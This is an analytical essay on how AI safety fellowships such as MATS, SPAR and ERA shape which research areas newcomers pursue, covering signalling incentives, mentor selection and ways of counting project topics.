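The numbers in this example are invented. An employer thinks 30 per cent of candidates are strong researchers, and it hires any candidate it thinks has a more than 50 per cent chance of being strong. Each candidate completes one project, which either looks successful to the person judging it or doesn't.

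| Project | Who judges it | Strong candidates who succeed | Weak candidates who succeed | Employer's confidence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Employer | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Conceptual | Employer | 25% | 15% | 42% |
| Conceptual | Trusted mentor | 50% | 10% | 68% |

The last column can be worked out using 200 hypothetical candidates, 60 strong and 140 weak. If they all do legible projects, 36 strong and 28 weak candidates succeed. Strong candidates make up 56 per cent of these 64, so the employer hires them all. If they all do conceptual projects, 15 strong and 21 weak candidates appear to succeed. Only 42 per cent of these are strong, so the employer hires nobody.

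Now suppose that a mentor whom the employer trusts can tell good conceptual work from bad. The mentor approves the work of 30 strong and 14 weak candidates, so 68 per cent of those approved are strong. The topic is the same as before, but the employer now has better evidence than a legible project would provide. The obstacle to conceptual work was therefore the employer's inability to judge it. This is consistent with what employers told MATS in late 2025 about the value of a trusted colleague's opinion.

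The mentor weakens the candidate's reason to choose the legible project but does not remove it. A strong candidate has a 60 per cent chance of being hired after a legible project, a 50 per cent chance after a conceptual project with the mentor's support, and no chance after a conceptual project without it. Even with the mentor, a candidate who cared only about getting the job would choose the legible project.

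These results depend on how well a project separates strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose close supervision or better coding tools let 30 per cent instead of 20 per cent of weak candidates succeed at the easy-to-judge project. A success would then raise the employer's confidence that a candidate is strong to only 46 per cent, which is too low for a job offer.

They also depend on who chooses each kind of project. The example assumes that 30 per cent of candidates are strong, whichever kind of project they choose. If the employer believed that 40 per cent of those who chose conceptual work were strong, an apparent success would raise its confidence to 53 per cent, enough for an offer even without the mentor. But if the employer doesn't believe this, it hires nobody with a conceptual project and never discovers whether it was wrong. Spence pointed out that employers' beliefs can persist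 in this way when those beliefs drive a group out of a job market.

### Why one success may be enough

A project that is easy to judge helps newcomers because they start below the 50 per cent confidence an employer needs to make an offer, so they lose nothing by failing. In the example, the employer starts with 30 per cent confidence in each candidate. Its confidence rises to 56 per cent for the 32 per cent of candidates who succeed, and falls to about 18 per cent for the 68 per cent who fail. Its average confidence across all candidates stays at 30 per cent.

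Suppose that a candidate has a confidence rating of 56 per cent after one successful project, and that luck in one project has no effect on the next. If the second project is legible and fails, the rating falls to 39 per cent. If it is conceptual and the employer sees nothing impressive in it, the rating falls only to 53 per cent, which is still enough for an offer. In this example, a candidate with one good paper can safely try a project that is harder to judge.

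One junior safety researcher wrote in an online discussion that almost all junior researchers have incentives to "paper grind" for longer than they should. The researcher thought one good paper was well worth having because it showed an ability to do safety research and made later applications easier. The researcher had since stopped concentrating on papers and was much happier, but would have stopped sooner if not for short-term grants that required visible progress.

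### Deadlines and repeated applications

A fellowship of about three months leaves little time for a project that starts with a long period of confusion. Spence showed that signalling can fail when the available signals are too large or too small. In his example, if workers can get only one unit of education or three, one unit does not distinguish the more productive workers from the less productive, and three cost more than they are worth to anyone. Conceptual research may have the same problem. A few weeks' work may produce notes that look much like anyone else's, while an argument that convinces experts could take a year. A benchmark or a set of experiments is easier to scale down to fit the time available.

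Extensions give fellows more time but can also bring publication deadlines. After its extension in spring 2024, MATS suggested giving fellows soft milestones that matched conference deadlines. These milestones would probably help people who struggle without structure, and they also suit projects that can become a paper by a fixed date.

Newcomers also have to persuade different people with each application. One person who applied to seven fellowships spent about 60 hours on the applications and reused much of the material. A newcomer can include the same paper or codebase in every application, and its value as evidence depends less than a reference's does on whether the committee knows the mentor.

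Each step may also require stronger evidence. One guide for applicants recommends starting with part-time, unpaid programmes, mainly to get a publication at a top conference, before applying to full-time ones. The guide estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship already had a first-author paper at a top conference or the equivalent. This estimate may be too high, but it will still influence applicants who believe it.

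In the worked example, suppose a more selective employer requires 75 per cent confidence. A candidate with one legible success is at 56 per cent. A second legible success would raise this to 79 per cent, while an apparent conceptual success without a trusted mentor would raise it only to 68 per cent. A candidate who could take a risk under the old standard now has a reason to do another legible project.

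The incentive to choose legible projects is also stronger if newcomers need a visible success at every stage. A strong candidate has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at one legible project and a 25 per cent chance at one conceptual project without a mentor. For two successes in a row, the chances fall to 36 per cent and about 6 per cent. If one success in several attempts were enough, each extra attempt would instead improve the chances of people with conceptual projects. Long grants and fellowships that tolerate a failed project therefore weaken the incentive to choose legible work.

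### Other reasons to choose the same projects

A fellow could choose an SAE or evaluation project without thinking about employers, and many probably believe in the work. One organiser of ILIAD, an alignment conference, described SAEs as exciting and research on overseeing AI systems as vitally important, despite sharing some concerns about the direction of the field. If fellows choose a topic because they believe in it, we would expect them to stay with it after getting a permanent job, and to leave it when the research goes badly, even if labs are still hiring for it.

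Fast feedback also attracts newcomers. An experiment on a current model may show within hours that an idea is wrong, whereas a flaw in a conceptual argument can go unnoticed for months. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay that criticises the field's priorities, compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. One of its imagined researchers can find no way to start on a hard problem and returns to easier ones, which she might do even if she weren't thinking about a job. One reader doubted that researchers behave this way, arguing that colleagues respect people who point out new difficulties.

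If fellows care most about feedback, they should choose quick experiments even when they can't publish the results. They should also avoid slow projects that employers would find easy to judge, such as a benchmark that takes two years to build. Fellows who are trying to impress employers should avoid the unpublishable experiments and choose the slow projects.

Existing skills may explain many choices more simply. A software engineer can start building an evaluation almost immediately, but might need months of reading to contribute to mathematical theory. If skills drive the choice, mathematicians who want lab jobs should still tend to choose theory, and engineers with no interest in a lab should still choose evaluations. Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their plans, because if labs and fellowships favour good engineers, the field will fill with people who would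 have preferred engineering problems anyway. Another reader of the essay thought this had probably shaped the field more than researchers' reluctance to face hard problems. MATS also rewards relevant experience, which would add to the effect.

Newcomers may also defer to senior researchers because they assume those researchers know more. Economists call an extreme version of this a cascade. Devenow and Welch give the example of an investor who has bad news about a stock but sees that three others have already bought it. The investor may reasonably decide that the three know better, and buy it too. Later investors can reason the same way, so a large crowd may end up relying on what the first few people knew.

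People in a cascade copy others because they are trying to make the right decision, not to protect their reputations, as in Scharfstein and Stein's account. Cascades can rest on so little information that a small amount of public news can reverse them. If fellows mostly defer to others, many should change topic when a respected researcher does, even if the available jobs and the experimental evidence stay the same. Some fellows may have little choice, because mentors often decide the projects.

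Unlike these other explanations, the job-market explanation predicts that fellows would be more willing to do conceptual work if they had a guaranteed job or several years of funding, even if their beliefs, skills and mentors stayed the same. It predicts the same effect if employers had a better way to judge such work.

Real events rarely separate the explanations this cleanly. When Google DeepMind deprioritized SAE research after disappointing results, newcomers simultaneously learned something about the research, senior people's opinion and future jobs. If fewer fellows then chose SAE projects, any of the three could be the reason.

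### What people have said about their motives

No one seems to have published a survey of why fellows chose their projects, so their motives must mostly be inferred from incentives, with support from a few personal accounts.

Some of these accounts support the job-market explanation. One MATS mentor wrote that legible projects do the most for fellows' careers, even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts but nothing especially legible, though the mentor believed it had encouraged deeper thinking later. For a recent MATS cohort, the mentor looked for people who would be happy to do the same without feeling much pressure to produce something. This is an informed opinion about fellows' incentives, but it is not a fellow's own explanation of why they chose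 a project.

Another newcomer spent about seven months of 2025 mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, and concluded that this meant learning to signal competence instead of becoming competent. That account doesn't cover how the newcomer chose a research topic, though. The person who applied to seven fellowships seemed to care about more than credentials. They found one programme's second round annoying because none of the projects were interesting, and thought another seemed risky for anyone with a clear research agenda because it assigned projects only after admitting people.

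People who write about their careers online are unlikely to be typical, and some motives are more embarrassing to admit than others. Fellows also may not know how much career prospects influenced their choice of topic, particularly if they came to believe in it after choosing it.

Alumni surveys record what people produced more than why they chose their projects. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, and 78 per cent said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without it. The most common type of publication (45 per cent) was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that publishes both conceptual essays and experiments. These figures show that MATS helped people publish, but not that they chose their projects in order to publish. The large share of forum posts suggests that many alumni were not writing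 only for conferences.

Mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme rated how strongly each fellow was motivated to reduce the risks from AI. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85 per cent of fellows received at least 6. A score of 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by this but might switch to something else if it became too inconvenient. Among fellows with scores of 5 or lower, 63 per cent had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27 per cent of those with higher scores. Fellows with lab mentors may have cared more about their careers, or lab mentors may have rated more strictly. The low-scoring group probably contained fewer than ten people, so the difference is weak evidence for either explanation.

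High scores don't rule out career motives either. A fellow who believes that the most useful safety research happens at frontier labs has an unselfish reason to want a job there, and so to choose a project that will help them get one. A reader who discussed the cohort's career plans with MATS thought the influence probably ran both ways. In their view, some people wanted to join labs because of the research they do, and others chose that research because they wanted to join.

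Programmes could learn more by asking applicants to rank the available projects twice, once as usual and once as if they already had a secure research job. Applicants might still give the answers they thought a committee wanted, so the second ranking would need to be anonymous and not be used in selection.

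## Who decides what a fellow works on?

In most fellowships, experienced researchers propose the projects they will mentor, often before they know who will carry them out. Fellows can usually choose only from these projects, so the number who work on a topic depends on how many mentors offer it as well as how many fellows want it.

### How MATS chose its mentors

In winter 2023–24, MATS chose mentors first and then looked for fellows who met each mentor's specifications. Rocket and colleagues said the main reason was that mentors could best judge who would contribute to their research. Funding was also a factor, because how much funders gave depended partly on their enthusiasm for the mentors, so the choice of mentors affected how many fellows MATS could afford.

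Researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form, and MATS's executive team considered six main questions:

- How much would this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
- What did trusted experts think of the researcher and the agenda?
- How much "exploration value" did the agenda have? In particular, could it lead the field to a new paradigm if the current ones failed?
- How much experience did the researcher have of research and mentoring?
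- What would the researcher do without support from MATS?
- How would supporting this researcher shape ideas and talent across the field?

None of these asks how many applicants wanted to work on the topic.

The last two questions concern the field as a whole. A mentor with a steady supply of PhD students, for example, might gain little from MATS. Rocket and colleagues also worried that choosing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the makeup of the field. They estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so a single MATS cohort of about 60 fellows was equal to about 12 per cent of it.

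MATS wanted a varied set of research bets, and its 23 mentors that winter worked on ten agendas. It could not afford all the fellows the mentors wanted, so it gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable. An experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, although a new mentor's first fellow could also take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, took ten of the 63 fellows. A cohort can therefore have mentors in many areas but most of its fellows in a few.

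MATS described its winter 2024–25 process as a "chain of trust" in which advisers selected mentors, mentors selected fellows, and fellows often selected the specific projects. This let MATS make reasonable choices in areas where its own staff were not experts. It also meant that advisers and mentors had already narrowed the options before fellows chose.

### When mentors propose the projects

Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, MATS mentors most commonly "shaped" their fellows' research, while some assigned topics or offered a list of possibilities.

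MATS's *Summer 2026* describes streams that give fellows different amounts of say over their projects. One stream, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks, assigns the direction and lets fellows decide on tactics. In a stream on AI control, the mentor proposes several projects but will also listen to fellows' ideas. At the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, the mentor and fellow agree on a project that suits the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences. In a more philosophical stream, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, fellows have until about the second week to settle on a topic.

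Another group of mentors shares a single "megastream", which starts with a pitch session run by Anthropic. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations present projects they would like to supervise. Fellows can pitch ideas too. They have about a week to try out projects before submitting their preferences, and get their assignments in the second week. Whoever pitched the project becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions at key milestones.

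In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors also pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. But Anthropic limits the choice to empirical questions that fit its research priorities. A fellow could not, for example, spend the four months on a purely mathematical theory of alignment.

Fellows may also hesitate to disagree with a mentor whose employer they hope to join. One Anthropic employee said the fellowship and MATS were probably the company's main source of recruits for safety jobs. In an online argument about whether two of the fellowship's papers were really safety research, someone defending the papers' supervisors thought that newcomers who wanted to be hired might not challenge a senior mentor even if they disagreed. If so, career hopes can affect a project by making fellows more willing to accept a mentor's suggestions, even if those hopes don't make them prefer legible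 topics.

SPAR and AI Safety Camp settle the topic even earlier, because people apply to particular projects. SPAR's *For Mentors* says that mentors direct or advise a team on a project they propose. In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, universities and many non-profits. According to SPAR, a suitable project can be done in three months by people working 5 to 20 hours a week, and has a clear account of how it would reduce catastrophic risk. A mentor with a slow or open-ended question may therefore drop it or scale it down before any applicant sees it.

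At AI Safety Camp, would-be project leads submit up to two proposals. The organisers help improve these over several weeks, then judge the improved versions. Leads then review applications and pick their own teams. AI Safety Camp accepts a wide range of proposals, from clarifying confused concepts to campaigning to stop AI development. One year of a PhD or an earlier safety fellowship is enough experience to lead a research project, so somebody who joins a team one year could propose a project the next. Team members have less say. For the 2026 round, AI Safety Camp had already selected the projects when it invited them to apply.

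### When fellows bring their own question

A few programmes let fellows start with their own question. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lets fellows on its research track choose their topic. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal with help from a supervisor. GovAI works on governance, though, so its fellows do not choose between, say, interpretability and alignment theory.

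ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, also covers technical safety. It accepts people first, then helps them develop their ideas and looks for suitable mentors, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. A research manager matches fellows with mentors based on each fellow's proposal, background and career goals, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fellows can suggest mentors, but ERA does not promise a particular one. Fellows' interests therefore influence which mentors ERA finds, at least as far as its contacts allow. ERA planned to take 30 to 35 people for winter 2027 across technical safety, governance and technical governance, so it is small compared with MATS.

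PIBBSS pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, biology and law with alignment mentors. Nora and Dusan describe its 2023 fellowship, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, in *Retrospective*. A handful of fellows pursued their own research without a mentor, which the organisers allowed only if they were excited about the idea and had enough evidence that the fellow could work alone. The organisers thought this worked well and partly made up for the shortage of mentors. That year's projects included a theory of abstraction in living things, a proposal to use tort law against catastrophic AI risk, and a search for a better decision-making algorithm. Most fellows were in the last years of a PhD or already had one, so their projects are weak evidence of what somebody new to research would choose.

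MATS has also made some room for fellows' own questions. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants could submit their own research proposal, but this would probably be more selective than applying under a mentor. Individual mentors may offer something similar. *Dave Banerjee* lists two projects on government use of AI and a third option, "Your own project", for fellows with an idea in a related area. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a problem of their choice within interpretability, and gave them a list of recommended problems.

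Until 2025, Pivotal selected fellows and then found them mentors. It then switched to a "mentor-first" approach, in which people apply to named researchers, so that projects would have a clear scope from the start and draw on the mentors' views about which contributions would be most valuable. It recommended ERA to applicants who would rather be matched later. Pivotal's reasons are sensible, because a beginner with nine weeks can easily lose three of them to a question that turns out to be too big.

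### What newcomers still decide

A newcomer's most important choice is probably where to apply. MATS lets applicants who reach the stream stage apply to as many streams as they like within their tracks. For winter 2027, it used both applicants' and mentors' rankings to decide on offers.

Many fellows do not get the stream they most wanted. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026. Forty of them joined their first choice, 26 their second or third, and 24 a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The remaining 18 joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted one. Of the 90 who joined a stream they had ranked, 27 per cent got their fourth choice or lower, so those fellows' projects are weak evidence of what they wanted to work on.

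After joining a stream, fellows choose among any project pitches and then narrow the question. Halfway through, MATS required its winter 2023–24 fellows to submit a research plan naming the risk they were addressing and explaining how their project would reduce it. Some had a great deal of freedom by then and did not always like it. One fellow told MATS that having a mentor who knew the project only at a high level was great for intellectual freedom, but that they would have liked the mentor to be more involved. Another felt that the direction was too open-ended and that they were mostly on their own.

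MATS designed the extension to make fellows gradually more independent of their mentors, so fellows should have the most freedom then. But when MATS chose people for the spring 2024 extension, it considered mentors' endorsements, grades for research plans and whether the fellow had independent funding. That funding typically came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A fellow who wanted to change topic therefore had reason to choose a new topic that both the old mentor and a grantmaker would like.

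### How mentors alone could concentrate the projects

A fellowship might have 50 places, 40 for evals and 10 for conceptual research, and 100 applicants, half of whom want each topic. If mentors fill all their places, 80 per cent of fellows work on evals, although only half the applicants wanted to. If 90 of the 100 applicants wanted evals, perhaps because they hoped for a job at a lab, 80 per cent of fellows would still work on evals, and the list of finished projects would look the same.

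Mentors may offer four times as many evals places for reasons unrelated to fellows' careers. They tend to offer projects close to their own work. Rocket and colleagues list progress on the mentor's projects among the most common benefits of mentoring. If labs and institutes employ more senior people in evals than in conceptual research, they will supply more evals mentors, and each will want help with evals.

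Funders can have the same effect, since they pay for many mentors as well as the fellowships. Grantmakers who spoke to MATS in 2024 preferred proposals within a few established directions. PIBBSS said in its *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship that it would open the next round once it had confirmed funding, and that it planned to explore support aimed at specific research directions. A programme that depends on funding for specific directions may have to settle its topics before selecting fellows.

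The concentration can also last, because fellows become mentors. Under its older rules, SPAR let senior researchers and technical staff at AI labs propose any AI safety project, but expected MATS fellows to propose something close to their own research. A fellow who joined an evals stream because it had an opening would then probably have offered evals projects to the next newcomers.

Fellows' career ambitions can influence their projects even when fellows have no say in what mentors choose. A lab may offer projects in the areas where it wants to recruit, and a considerate mentor may choose something publishable to help the fellow find a job.

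### Separating supply from demand

The number of applications per place would help distinguish the two causes. In the invented example, if applicants are evenly split, each conceptual place has five applicants and each evals place has 1.25. If 90 per cent want evals, each conceptual place has one applicant and each evals place has 2.25.

In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors' acceptance rates implied from 3 to 38 applicants per place, but Rocket and colleagues did not say which topics had the fewest or most. The ratios below are based on summer 2026 figures for each track in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

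| Track | Applicants | Applicants per offer | Ranked by at least one stream | Ranked but not offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 16 | 147 | 40 |
| Theory | 687 | 19 | 75 | 39 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 19 | 25 | 5 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 26 | 30 | 13 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 46 | 14 | 8 |

In summer 2026, theory seems to have lacked places more than applicants. It had slightly more applicants per offer than the empirical track, whereas it should have had fewer if newcomers were avoiding it. Theory applicants also made up 39 of the 63 people on the waiting list, although fewer than a third of all applicants had chosen theory. At least one stream had thought each of them good enough to rank.

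This is only a rough indication. Applicants could choose several tracks, so empirical streams may have ranked some of the 39, and some streams may rank more people than others. Applicants may also choose tracks where they expect to find places, so demand for a track may partly reflect how many places it has. Theory at MATS includes a good deal of mathematics, so it is not the same as conceptual research.

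Figures for each stream would be more informative, especially if they also showed how many applicants the mentor considered good enough. SPAR could add the number of applications to its spring 2026 list, which already includes the topic and the mentors' employers for each of 137 projects. Programmes could also report the topics of the mentors they turned down. If many conceptual researchers offered to mentor and were rejected, the programmes' selection would be limiting the supply. If few offered, the shortage would be due to who has a senior job.

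In 2025, Pivotal began requiring applicants to choose a mentor first. If the supply of mentors matters most, its mix of topics should then have moved towards the mentors' specialities. Other things changed that year, including the models available to study, so ERA, which kept choosing fellows first, would be a useful comparison group.

None of these figures would show why fellows want a topic. A stream on sparse autoencoders with 40 applicants per place might attract people who believe in the research, people who want a job at a lab, or both.

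## How were fellowship projects divided among research areas?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was the largest research area in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort and featured in 52 per cent of final presentations. In the previous cohort, evals and demonstrations of what models can do made up about a third of projects, and the most common kind of interpretability made up about a fifth. MATS does not seem to have published a similar breakdown for the rest of 2024 or for 2025, so most of what is known about those years comes from two cohorts.

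### MATS, cohort by cohort

This table combines shares that MATS has published with some calculated from its other figures. A dash means there is no figure for that area. The rows count different things, so they do not form a continuous series.

| Cohort | What the share counts | Interpretability | Evals | Oversight | Theory | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Projects | About 20% (mechanistic only) | About 33% (with capability demonstrations) | – | – | – |
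| Winter 2023–24 | Final presentations | 52% (37% mechanistic) | – | – | – | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows | 44% | – | 17% | – | – |
| Summer 2024 | Mentors | – | – | – | – | At least 10% |
| Summer 2026 | Offers, by tracks the applicant chose | Part of empirical (85%) | Part of empirical (85%) | Part of empirical (85%) | 29% | 16% technical, 13% policy and strategy |
| Winter 2027 | Streams | Part of empirical (60%) | Part of empirical (60%) | Part of empirical (60%) | 10% | 19% |

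Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 15 mentors supervised 60 fellows in summer 2023. MATS's *Summer 2023* divides the fellows' work into 12 research areas. A fifth of the projects were on interpretability, counting only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model. Nearly half were on neither mechanistic interpretability nor evals. These included agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed agents), cooperative AI, and activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity.

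Some researchers would also call activation engineering interpretability, so the best comparison for the fifth is the 37 per cent of winter talks on mechanistic interpretability rather than the broader 52 per cent.

The winter fellows gave ten-minute talks over two days, and the first day was entirely about interpretability. Less than half of the fellows worked on it (44 per cent, or about 28 of 63), according to a reply to a reader of the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. The reader had noticed that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top when 23 fellows chose the organisations they most wanted to see at a career fair. According to the reply, this was because the labs had world-leading teams in the areas where most of the cohort worked.

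Interpretability's share of talks was higher than its share of fellows, and the reason is not obvious. Neel Nanda's ten fellows began their projects in pairs, so they may have given only about five talks, which should have lowered interpretability's share of talks. Perhaps MATS counted every talk that featured interpretability at all, but assigned each fellow to only one area.

Nanda's stream also substantially raised the share of fellows working on interpretability. Outside it, about 18 of 53 fellows (34 per cent) worked on interpretability, compared with 44 per cent of all fellows.

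The available sources for most other cohorts give only the size and a list of topics. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors for 2022–23, and MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* lists about 90 fellows and 40 mentors for summer 2024. Longterm Wiki lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025.

The lists of topics are too selective to show which research areas were missing. MATS's *Winter 2024* gives that cohort's research areas as mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). It doesn't mention theory, although the ten agendas in the retrospective include provable AI safety and cooperative AI.

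### What the percentages count

Counting mentors would have understated interpretability's share in winter 2023–24, because Nanda made up 4 per cent of the mentors but had 16 per cent of the fellows. The summer 2024 figure for governance is also a count of mentors. At least four of about 40 worked on governance, but they may have had more or less than a tenth of the fellows.

Shares of applicants are only a loose measure of interest. In summer 2026, 31 per cent of applicants to MATS chose the theory track, and 29 per cent of offers went to people who had chosen it. Theory makes up only 10 per cent of the streams listed for winter 2027. These figures are compatible because applicants could choose several tracks, but theory can look popular or neglected depending on which one is quoted.

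Counting the projects on offer works better for some programmes than others. yeedrag (2025) notes in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* that MATS applicants, unlike SPAR applicants, may not settle on a project until after they are admitted. A single MATS stream may also contain projects on very different topics. The summer 2026 "megastream", for example, covered control, oversight, interpretability, model welfare and security, among other areas. Counting it as one empirical stream is correct but does not show how many of its fellows worked on interpretability.

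Papers are easy to find, but counting them can give a distorted picture of a cohort. Two of the summer 2023 papers that MATS lists had largely the same authors and almost the same finding. Each showed that anyone could remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A count of papers would include this work twice and leave out fellows whose projects never became papers.

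Citation counts are even more misleading. On MATS's list, a paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the summer 2023 cohort has 1,062 citations, while an interpretability paper from the same cohort on how a model learns common German phrases has six. People who know the cohort mainly through its most famous papers could easily overestimate how many fellows worked on SAEs.

Fellows' later work may differ from their fellowship projects. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in winter 2022–23, published work on mechanistic interpretability and founded Apollo Research, which now offers MATS streams on monitoring AI systems and the science of scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing aims of their own). Hobbhahn would be counted under interpretability if fellows were classified by project, but might not be if they were classified by job.

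There is little systematic evidence about alumni's research areas. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, the analysis of 647 alumni profiles, leaves comparing specialisms across fellowships to future research. One author's estimate for the whole field, in the guide for applicants that recommends starting with part-time programmes, is that more than 80 per cent of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work. The guide divides technical research into experiments and what is essentially mathematics, so it is unclear where somebody who works mainly by argument belongs.

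### Projects that belong to several areas

Many projects fit more than one area. One summer 2023 fellow worked on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for knowledge useful in making biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The WMDP paper also introduced a way to remove such knowledge by controlling a model's internal representations. The project could count as evals, biosecurity, or a method for making models safer, and its method draws on ideas close to interpretability. The same fellow also co-authored a paper on representation engineering, which studies and changes how models represent concepts such as honesty, so any single label for the fellow would leave out much of the work.

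Theory projects can also be hard to classify. A mathematician in the summer 2024 cohort used both category theory and computational tests to work on natural latents, a theory of when different agents will form the same concepts. This project might count as empirical if the term covers any project with experiments.

Each track's share of the winter 2027 streams depends on how the streams are counted. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* sorts 62 streams into seven tracks, but 19 appear in more than one track, so there are 82 entries. The table gives each track's share by three methods. The first divides the track's stream count by the 62 streams, the second divides it by the 82 entries, and the third splits each stream equally among its tracks, so a stream in two tracks counts as half in each.

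| Track | Streams | Share of 62 streams | Share of 82 entries | Share with streams split | Streams in this track only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | 60% | 45% | 49% | 24 |
| Policy and governance | 12 | 19% | 15% | 16% | 8 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 15% | 11% | 9% | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 7 | 11% | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| Founding and field-building | 7 | 11% | 9% | 8% | 3 |
| Theory | 6 | 10% | 7% | 6% | 2 |
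| Systems security | 4 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 2 |

Empirical research makes up well over half of the programme or slightly less than half, depending on how streams are counted. The share for theory varies more in proportion, because six streams (10 per cent) do some theory but only two (3 per cent) do theory alone. The Alignment Research Center runs one of these two, and the researcher Richard Ngo runs the other. The remaining four are also in the empirical track.

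The shares in the third column add up to 132 per cent. When programmes allow several labels per project, one area's share can rise without any other area's falling. If MATS added an evals component to every interpretability project, the share for evals would grow while the share for interpretability stayed the same. Similarly, the 52 per cent of talks that featured interpretability may include some that also featured other areas.

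New labels can also make research areas appear to change when the work hasn't. Seven of the nine biosecurity streams are in the empirical track as well. If MATS gave each stream a single label and put these seven under biosecurity, the empirical track would shrink from 37 streams to 30, even though the work would be the same. MATS had five tracks in summer 2026, including separate ones for technical governance and for policy and strategy. By winter 2027 it had seven, with strategy in its own track and technical governance under policy, so even cohorts in consecutive years are hard to compare by track.

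The MATS tracks are poorly suited to comparing interpretability, evals and oversight with conceptual research. The empirical track includes all three, along with control, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and robustness. The theory track covers both mathematical and philosophical work, but some conceptual questions could also fit under strategy and forecasting, which includes how quickly AI might advance and how to model the risks.

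### Other programmes and the present mix

Garg tried to look beyond MATS in an analysis published on 2 December 2026, which tags each project and mentor stream on the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp with research themes. Garg had read many such lists while applying for short-term research jobs, and came to see each project as a bet by senior researchers on a particular agenda. Tagging the lists helps show what mentors now offer newcomers, but not what applicants want or what fellows finish, and it cannot fill the gap for 2023 to 2025. Combining the lists also mixes units of very different sizes. A SPAR project may occupy a few people part-time, while a MATS stream may support several full-time fellows.

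The overall share for a research area could depend on how the entries are weighted, as an invented example shows. Suppose 27 of SPAR's 137 spring projects (20 per cent) and 31 of MATS's 62 winter streams (50 per cent) were about evals. Counting every entry equally gives 29 per cent overall, which is closer to SPAR's share because its list is longer. Counting the two programmes equally gives 35 per cent, and counting hours of work would probably give more, since MATS is full-time.

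Programmes also use different categories. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists four: technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the overlap between AI and biology. A fellow studying sparse autoencoders and one proving theorems about agents would both come under technical safety. Most Pivotal fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, so someone could read these to sort the projects more finely.

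Programmes may mean different things by the same label. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists a study of experts' views on AI safety under technical governance, along with a proposal for "reliance drills" to monitor how dependent people have become on AI. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* adds, under the same heading, a project that uses several benchmarks to forecast when AI agents will reach important capabilities. MATS might well put that forecasting project in its empirical track, as evals, or in strategy and forecasting.

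A programme's reputation is also a poor guide to what its fellows work on. In its review of its 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS named advances in mechanistic interpretability among the strong results, though people might expect its fellows to do mostly conceptual work because it recruits from other disciplines.

The choice of which programmes to count can affect the shares more than any of these labels. Participants in GovAI's winter and summer fellowships spend three months on AI governance, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. Including these fellowships would raise governance's share of all fellowship work, while counting only technical programmes would make governance look much rarer than it is. Adding programmes together also counts some people twice. Among the alumni whose LinkedIn profiles were collected, 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR.

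### Which changes the figures support

Mechanistic interpretability probably did grow at MATS between summer 2023 and winter 2023–24. Its share rose from about a fifth of projects to 37 per cent of talks, an increase too large to come entirely from the change in what MATS counted. The increase does not show that junior researchers' interests changed, because 16 of the 23 winter mentors were new to MATS.

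It is less clear whether interpretability then declined. Rocket and colleagues thought that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented in the winter cohort, and MATS planned to reduce its share in the next one and increase evals, oversight and control. MATS intended to do this by choosing mentors and setting how many fellows each received, even though mechanistic interpretability remained popular with applicants. If the plan worked, evals would have grown in summer 2024 without more newcomers wanting to work on them. MATS's description of that cohort lists all of these areas except control, but it doesn't give their shares, so there is no way to check whether the mix changed as planned.

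The growth of governance is better documented. MATS historically focused on technical research and excluded governance, apart from occasional work for policymakers. It planned to have at least two technical governance mentors for summer 2024 and ended up with at least four governance mentors, though they may not all have been technical. For winter 2027 it has 12 policy and governance streams. Mentors and streams are different units, but that difference cannot explain an increase from almost nothing to 12.

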